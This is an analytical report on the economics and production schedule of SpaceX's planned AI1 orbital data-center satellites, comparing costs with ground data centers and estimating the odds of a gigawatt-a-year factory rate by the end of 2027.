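Solar panel prices have fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s, one of the best records of any product. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found a rate of about 20% for the labor needed to build airplanes. People who estimate spacecraft costs expect less, usually 5 to 15%. Production of most satellite designs ends after a few dozen copies, so there is little evidence for runs of thousands.

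SpaceX's rockets give a rough idea of how quickly its costs fall as it builds more. Granda, an analyst, assumes that the cost of a Falcon 9 upper stage, which SpaceX builds new for every flight, fell from $12 million in 2017 to $10 million in 2025. The number built grew about thirteenfold in that time, so the learning rate (the fall in cost with each doubling of the number built) was only about 5%, or 12% if Granda's figures aren't already adjusted for inflation. These figures don't come from SpaceX's accounts.

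The costs of AI1's parts probably won't all fall at the same rate. SpaceX has already built about 14,000 Starlinks, so another 6,667 satellites would increase its experience with shared parts such as lasers by less than half. Even at a 20% learning rate, those parts would get only about 12% cheaper. The folding radiator has the most room for savings because SpaceX has almost no experience making it. There is least room for savings on the computer, since Nvidia already makes its chips by the million and sets the price.

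Higher volume also spreads the cost of the factory over more satellites. SpaceX hasn't said what the satellite and solar buildings will cost. If the buildings and their machines cost $5 billion and produced a gigawatt of satellites a year for five years, they would add $1 to the cost of each watt. At a tenth of that output, they would add $10, which is more than the budget for the satellite itself. A factory this size makes sense only if it is kept busy, and that depends on how often Starship flies.

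### Hardware that nobody can repair

SpaceX warned in a confidential draft of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that orbital computers "will not be easily repaired or upgraded", so failures might force it to write them off early. Bain reports that the start-up Starcloud demonstrated computing in orbit in 2025, though on a far smaller scale, so SpaceX overstated when it also said that nobody had ever tried to operate AI computers there.

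Failures raise the cost of the watts that still work:

cost per working watt = (computer + satellite + launch) ÷ share that works

If the computer costs $35 per watt, the satellite $8 and launch $1.40, the total is about $44 per watt. Losing an average of 10% of the computing over the satellite's life raises the cost of each working watt to $49, and losing 30% raises it to $63. That $14 difference is more than SpaceX would save per watt by cutting the launch price from $1,000 a kilogram to $100.

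This is why a cheap satellite can end up costing more. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor, told Scientific American that elaborate cooling systems add ways to fail, and that tiny failure rates become large problems at this scale. If a bad batch of pumps disabled 1% of a year's satellites, SpaceX would lose 67 satellites and the computers on board, worth about $350 million in total.

The draft also says that SpaceX doesn't usually insure its satellites or rockets. A $10 million Starship flight carrying 48 AI1s would have about $250 million of computers on board. Losing one flight in a hundred would add about $3 million to the average cost of a flight.

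SpaceX expects its satellites to wear out before the computers they carry. A processor that could have worked for seven years would then burn up with its satellite after five. Its last years are worth less than its first, but SpaceX would still lose a processor that a ground operator could use or sell.

### What outside studies found

Elbert and colleagues compared the total cost of owning a data center for 20 years in orbit and on the ground. They estimate $660 to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 to $300 million on the ground, so orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much today. If launch costs fall by two-thirds and satellites weigh half as much, orbit would cost 1.8 times as much with 30% of satellites failing and 1.5 times as much with 10% failing. In their best case, with a fully developed Starship, larger satellites and a 5% failure rate, it would cost 1.1 times as much.

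Launch accounts for only about a fifth of the estimated total cost of an orbital data center. Even with free launches, it would cost about twice as much as one on the ground. GPUs make up about half the orbital total, and they alone cost more than running and equipping a ground data center for 20 years. So most of the extra cost of orbit seems to come from buying more computers, or more expensive ones, to replace those that fail or burn up.

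Some of their assumptions are more pessimistic than SpaceX's design. Their launch cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, at $1,500 per kilogram, implies 50 watts per kilogram, compared with 70 for SpaceX's design. They also assume a 400-square-meter radiator for a 100-kilowatt satellite, though they acknowledge that AI1's much smaller radiator suggests faster progress in cooling.

Bain is more optimistic. It finds that a 100-megawatt constellation would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than a similar center on the ground, and that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Bain assumes that computers cost the same in both places and last five years, and says the cost of launch has to fall to between $50 and $100 a kilogram. But some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It says that launching the system at $600 a kilogram would cost more than the computers, but its estimate of 1,000 Falcon 9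 flights per gigawatt implies a launch cost of about $14 a watt, half of what SpaceX has been paying for computers.

*Orbital Data Centers* finds that general computing for users on the ground pays only if the satellites are light, long-lived, steadily used, and very cheap to build and launch. It finds a better case for processing data that satellites collect themselves, because they then have less to send down. But a gigawatt a year is far more computing than today's observation satellites need.

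Orbital data centers don't have to be cheaper than those on the ground if customers will pay extra for them. Elbert and colleagues expect them to win 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, with some of the demand coming from governments that want their data kept out of other countries. But the largest category in their forecast is work that can wait, such as generating videos in batches. Customers have little reason to pay extra to run this work in orbit, because it can also go to the cheapest site on the ground.

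### What SpaceX has claimed

Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. SpaceX argued in its license application that near-constant sunlight would reduce operating costs, according to Gizmodo. That is probably true, but operating costs are the smaller part of the total cost. Tech Times noted in June that SpaceX had not shown that orbit would be cheaper overall.

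The company was more careful with investors. In its draft prospectus, SpaceX warns that orbital computing might never be commercially viable and that its estimates of capital spending may be wrong because many of its products are "novel and untested". SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for Europeans, lists the cost of building at an unprecedented scale among the main risks. The American prospectus says SpaceX expects to invest for several years before its data centers, on the ground and in orbit, bring its AI business lasting profits, even excluding depreciation. None of these documents gives a cost per watt for AI1.

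### Which assumption matters most

In a case favorable to orbit, the computer costs $35 a watt, the satellite $8 and launch $1.40, and 5% of computing is lost. On the ground, the same computer plus five years in a facility that costs $17 a watt to build comes to about $44 a watt. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|
| Favorable case | 1.1 times |
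| Launch costs $30 a watt, as in the BCG article | 1.7 times |
| The satellite costs $35 a watt | 1.7 times |
| 30% of computing is lost | 1.4 times |
| The ground facility costs $2.70 a watt | 1.2 times |
| Expensive launch, expensive satellite and 30% lost | 3.2 times |

Supporters and skeptics disagree most visibly about launch costs, but much of that disagreement is about when those costs will fall. Elbert and colleagues also expect launch to fall to perhaps $100 a kilogram. If it does, the main questions will be how much the satellite costs to build and how often it fails, both of which depend on the factory. Those two figures also have the least evidence behind them, because nobody has built an AI1.

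If computers become more expensive, a satellite's reliability could matter more relative to what SpaceX pays for it. Futurum Group reports that Nvidia's guidance for its next generation points toward $100 a watt. At that price, adding $35 a watt for the satellite around the computer would make orbit 1.3 times as expensive as the ground, instead of 1.7 times. Losing 30% of the computing would, by itself, still make orbit 1.4 times as expensive.

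## How likely is a gigawatt-a-year rate by the end of 2027?

Gigasat is very unlikely to reach a gigawatt-a-year rate by the end of 2027. A fair estimate is a 3% chance that it finishes satellites at that rate for even one week by then, and less for a full month. SpaceX has not withdrawn the goal, but Musk now expects the first AI satellites to launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. The factory would therefore have to reach that rate before engineers had learned much from the first satellites in orbit.

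### The dates so far

| When in 2026 | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | SpaceX, in its prospectus | Deployment of AI satellites to begin "as early as 2028" |
| Before the June listing | Investors' accounts, reported by Reuters | First demonstrations in orbit by late 2027 |
| June 8 | Musk, in the video | An annualized gigawatt by the end of 2027 |
| August 4 | Musk, on the earnings call | First launches "next year" |
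| August 24 | Musk, in a post | First launches in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale" in 2028 |
| October 20 | Gwynne Shotwell, on the earnings call | First launches in 2027 |

The date for the first launch has hardly moved since June, but the planned pace after it has become vaguer. In June Musk gave a number for the end of 2027. In August his target was only "significant scale" a year after that date, and he didn't say how many satellites that meant. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026), an account of the June video, had already summarized the plan as building orbital data centers in two to three years, which is closer to what SpaceX has said since.

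On the August call, Musk said the AI satellite was "not some sort of far-future, distant thing". *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month* reported that "operational" satellites would start launching in 2027, but Musk doesn't call them that in SpaceX's transcript, so the first ones could be test models.

In August, Musk gave the AI satellites a paragraph of their own. His opening remarks on the October call, as 金融界 reported them, covered Starship, Starlink, data centers on the ground and the company's Grok AI models, but not the AI satellites. Shotwell mentioned them briefly, in the same sentence as the new mobile phone satellites. This change is weak evidence that the goal has slipped, since executives leave many things out of a speech.

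On the same October call, Musk lowered his forecast for Starship. In August he had expected at least one flight a day within about a year. He now expected one a week at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, possibly more by December. Two flights a week, each carrying 100 tons of AI1s and nothing else, would launch about 0.73 gigawatts a year. If Musk's June goal was about launches, meeting it would take more than the two flights a week he forecasts for most of the second half of 2027.

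SpaceX could therefore meet the goal only as a rate of production. The factory would be building at full speed in December 2027, and SpaceX would store the satellites until it had rockets to launch them in 2028.

### Prototypes

According to some reports, SpaceX will fly prototypes in early 2027. That would greatly help the schedule by giving engineers most of a year to find faults before the factory sped up. But that date conflicts with Musk's August 24 post, unless he wasn't counting test hardware. Neither Musk in August nor Shotwell in October gave a separate date for prototypes.

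In November 2025, Google announced that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a company that photographs Earth from orbit. The prototypes are meant to test Google's AI chips in space and laser links between satellites.

SpaceX could run a similar test cheaply by fitting a few GPUs to a Starlink V3 satellite. It would learn how radiation affects the chips and software, but almost nothing about the folding radiator, which has to work at full size.

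### How production usually speeds up

A new product normally goes through four stages before a factory reaches full rate:

1. **Prototype.** Engineers build a few units largely by hand and change the design as they find problems.
2. **Qualification.** They shake, heat and cool a complete unit more severely than it should ever experience in use. If it fails, they change the design and test again.
3. **Pilot run.** Production staff build a small batch with the tools and suppliers they will use later. This exposes a different kind of fault, such as a joint that an engineer can seal but a machine can't.
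4. **Ramp.** The factory adds machines and shifts, and output rises until some step can't keep up. Engineers fix that step, and then another one becomes the slowest.

The last stage is hard to forecast because a problem in one step can delay all the others. When Tesla began making the Model 3 in 2017, the main problem was assembling battery modules, which was done hundreds of miles from the car plant. Tesla had to redesign part of the line and do some of the work by hand. Musk later admitted that the company had automated too much.

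Companies can save time by overlapping the stages, but they risk building many units with the same fault. The Pentagon did this with the F-35 fighter, ordering many aircraft long before flight tests were complete, and then had to pay to modify planes it had already received. In 2012 its acting head of procurement, Frank Kendall, called the decision "acquisition malpractice." Satellites would be harder to fix after launch because, unlike the F-35s, they couldn't be brought back to a hangar.

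First launches and full-rate production could happen in the same quarter if SpaceX is willing to build hundreds of satellites before it knows whether the first few work. Its history suggests it would want a pause. SpaceX launched the first batch of 60 Starlinks in May 2019 and lost contact with three of them within weeks. It launched the second batch, with an improved design, in November. A similar six-month pause after a first launch in October 2027 would last until April 2028.

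### How long other factories took

Satellite factories have rarely had to produce at high volume, so there are few precedents. The table includes two of Tesla's car factories because Musk set their targets.

| Factory | Starting point | High rate reached | Time | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Redmond | Two test satellites in orbit, February 2018 | About 28 a week, summer 2020 | About 2½ years | Launched the first 60 by mid-2019, as Musk had demanded |
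| Amazon, Kirkland, Washington | Two prototypes in orbit, October 2023 | "Tens" a week, May 2026 | About 2½ years | First production satellites launched about a year late |
| OneWeb, Florida | First six satellites in orbit, February 2019 | Nearly two a day, early 2020 | About 1 year | Factory opened more than a year late |
| Tesla Model 3, California | First deliveries, July 2017 | 5,000 cars a week, June 2018 | 11 months | Six months late |
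| Tesla Model 3, Shanghai | Trial production, October 2019 | Able to make 3,000 a week, January 2020 | About 3 months | On time |

If the first AI1 reached orbit in October 2027 and production then grew as quickly as OneWeb's, Gigasat would reach a high rate in about October 2028. At Starlink's or Amazon's pace, it would take until spring 2030. A rate of 128 to 160 satellites a week is also far higher than any of the three factories reached in the time shown. SpaceX now has advantages those factories lacked, above all the experience of building more than 10,000 satellites.

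Amazon's factory started slowly, but that was only part of the reason for its delay. The company planned to launch its first production satellites in the first half of 2024 but didn't do so until April 2025. When it asked the FCC in January 2026 for two more years to launch half its constellation, it blamed a shortage of rockets. SpaceX would have a similar problem if Starship fell behind Gigasat.

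OneWeb, an internet satellite company, had an easier manufacturing task than SpaceX. Each of its satellites weighed about 150 kilograms, less than a tenth as much as an AI1. Its partner Airbus also built the first few in Toulouse, France, where engineers could work out the assembly steps before staff in Florida had to follow them quickly.

Tesla's Shanghai plant was faster still, for much the same reason. Tesla had been building the Model 3 in California for more than two years, so in China only the factory was new. At Gigasat, both the factory and the satellite are new. SpaceX could avoid starting up both at once by building the first AI1s in Redmond, where its experienced satellite builders work, and then copying the process in Texas, but it has not said that it will.

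### Seven doublings in thirteen weeks

The goal can also be compared with these factories by how often output has to double. Suppose Gigasat is finishing one AI1 a week at the start of October 2027. To reach 128 a week, its output must double seven times:

1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128

There are 92 days from October 1 to the end of the year, so output would have to double every 13 days.

The Model 3 ramp was much slower. Tesla made 260 cars in the third quarter of 2017, an average of 20 a week, and 5,031 in the last week of June 2018. Weekly output doubled about eight times in roughly 320 days, or once every 40 days. At that pace, Gigasat would go from one satellite a week in October 2027 to 128 a week in early July 2028. To reach that rate by the end of 2027, it would have to be finishing one satellite a week by late March 2027.

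The main assembly building is unlikely to be open by March. Even if SpaceX builds it as fast as the first terminal plant, it would open no earlier than September. SpaceX could start production in remodeled space in the existing plant, but there is no public sign that it is about to build even one complete AI1 a week.

The Model 3 also shows how a company can reach a production rate without sustaining it. Tesla made those 5,031 cars partly on an extra line in a tent, with workers on long shifts. Over the next three months it averaged about 4,100 a week, 19% below the record week. Musk's goal for Gigasat is an annualized rate with no minimum duration, so SpaceX could meet it with a similar burst in late December, for example by holding back nearly finished satellites and completing them all in one week. Investors would learn little about the factory from such a week.

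### Musk's record

Musk is well known for missing dates, but he has missed some kinds much more often than others.

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Starship in orbit within six months (September 28, 2019) | September 28, 2026 |
| Cybertruck production to begin in late 2021 | First deliveries in November 2023 |
| Cybertruck to reach 250,000 a year during 2025 | About 20,000 sold in the United States that year |
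| First Starlink V3 launches in early 2026 | First test in July, first in orbit in September |
| 60 Falcon launches in 2022 | 61 |
| 100 Falcon launches in 2023 | 96 |
| Next Starship flight at the end of August 2026 | Four weeks late |
| Next Starship flight in November 2026 | On time |

The long misses are all for things that SpaceX or Tesla had never made before. Starship reached orbit exactly seven years after Musk said he wanted it there in less than six months. He met or nearly met the Falcon targets, which were for doing more of something SpaceX already did every week. He has also been fairly accurate about things only a month or two away.

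Outsiders sometimes predict Starship's timing well too. After the first flight of the current version, The Space Review wrote that Starship could begin deploying Starlink satellites in the second half of 2026, and it did. However, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue* (Hill, 2026) reports that SpaceX ended the planned ten-hour September mission early because of an engine problem.

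The gigawatt goal belongs with the long misses, because Musk set it 18 months ahead for a satellite that was still being designed. The Cybertruck comparison is a little unfair, since weak demand as well as slow production kept the truck's numbers down, whereas SpaceX would buy its own satellites, at least at first.

Musk also sets some targets higher than he expects to reach. In August he told analysts that he expected SpaceX to fall about a quarter short of its 20-gigawatt target for power and cooling on the ground. If he did the same with the gigawatt-a-year target, he expected a lower rate than he named. But in June he called that figure his "best guess," which suggests he believed it then.

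### The best case for the date

SpaceX's plans for computing on the ground have moved faster than it forecast. In August it expected to have more than 2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, and by October it expected 2.5 to 3. Gigasat requires some of the same skills, such as putting up buildings quickly, installing power equipment and getting suppliers to deliver early.

A lack of money is unlikely to hold SpaceX back. It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company planned to roughly double its capital spending in the fourth quarter, from $19.6 billion in the third. If SpaceX was unsure a machine would work, it could buy several versions and keep whichever one did, which few satellite makers could afford.

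AI may also shorten the design work. Musk said in August that Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had ever produced, and that this would make it "by far the best engineer." He was promoting a product, but AI agents can already do long software tasks, and a satellite needs a lot of software. They can also compare many radiator and wing designs on a computer before anyone builds one, though they can do little to speed up physical work such as vibration testing and pouring concrete.

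The last argument for the date is that SpaceX could define the goal loosely enough to meet it easily. If it counted peak power, used the larger version of the satellite and measured a single week, it would need only 77 satellites that week. Redmond already finishes about that many a week, though each of these would be several times heavier than a Starlink V2 Mini. Tom's Hardware found a 2027 production start credible, but starting production is much easier than reaching full rate.

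### What outside analysts expect

Few analysts who have studied SpaceX doubt its ability to build satellites in general. In a report for PitchBook early in 2026, Granda recommended the company to investors who could wait three to five years, and wrote that "Execution timing, not the directional thesis, is the primary risk." The report came out before Musk had shown AI1 or named a gigawatt-a-year target.

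Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of the chips. Of these, only cooling directly affects how many satellites Gigasat can finish in December 2027. A launch shortage would matter later, once finished satellites piled up, and chips that age too fast would matter later still.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the consulting firms Bain and BCG all think orbital data centers are years away from paying off. They question whether a large fleet makes sense. SpaceX could in principle build satellites at a loss, but these doubts give it a reason to pause and review the results of the first launches before spending billions of dollars on the next thousand satellites.

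### What has to happen in order

SpaceX can work on the solar cells, computers, buildings and rockets at the same time, but five steps for the satellite itself are harder to overlap. The durations below are rough guesses, counted from early December 2026. The fast column assumes that nothing fails badly.

| Step | Fast | More usual |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the size of the satellite and finish the design | 2 months | 6 months |
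| Build a complete satellite and qualify it | 3 months | 8 months |
| Launch it and check it in orbit | 2 months | 6 months |
| Correct the faults and change the tools | 2 months | 6 months |
| Go from about one satellite a week to the full rate | 3 months | 9 months |
| **Total** | **12 months** | **35 months** |
| **Full rate reached** | **December 2027** | **November 2029** |

In the fast column, Gigasat just reaches the goal by the end of 2027, so the date isn't physically impossible. But that schedule requires a satellite in orbit by about June 2027, and Musk's date for the first launch is the fourth quarter. If the launch comes in October and the remaining steps all go at the fast pace, Gigasat reaches full rate around the beginning of May 2028. SpaceX could still make the date by starting the production ramp before the launch, but it would risk a fault in every satellite.

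The last step, ramping up production, is probably the slowest because it depends on every part and every machine, including some that nobody has used before. More engineers and longer hours can shorten the design work, and SpaceX controls when its own rockets fly. The folding, liquid-filled radiator is the part most likely to cause trouble, because SpaceX has never mass-produced one. A slow leak that appears only after several days of testing could hold up hundreds of satellites.

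The first step, settling the satellite's design, is the most urgent. Musk enlarged the satellite in July, and toolmakers can't finish equipment for a wing or a radiator until its size is final.

### Rough odds

The probabilities below are judgments based on this record, not published forecasts. "Full rate" means building 128 satellites of the June design a week, or larger satellites with the same total peak power.

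| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one Starmind satellite in orbit by the end of 2027 | 40% |
| At least 100 finished by the end of 2027 | 10% |
| One week at full rate by the end of 2027 | 3% |
| A whole month at full rate by the end of 2027 | 1% |
| A whole month at full rate by the end of 2028 | 12% |

The 40% estimate is fairly high because a single satellite could be almost handmade and could share a Starship with Starlink V3s. It is below half because Musk's date leaves at most three months for delays before the end of the year, and the V3 slipped by at least that much. The estimate drops to 10% for the assembly line because companies usually take a long time to get from a working satellite to a working line.

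Extending the deadline to the end of 2028 raises the probability less than the factory comparisons alone would suggest. SpaceX might well be able to build satellites at a gigawatt a year by then, but it would have little reason to unless Starship could launch them and the first ones had worked. Musk could also decide that the chips were worth more in data centers in Memphis.
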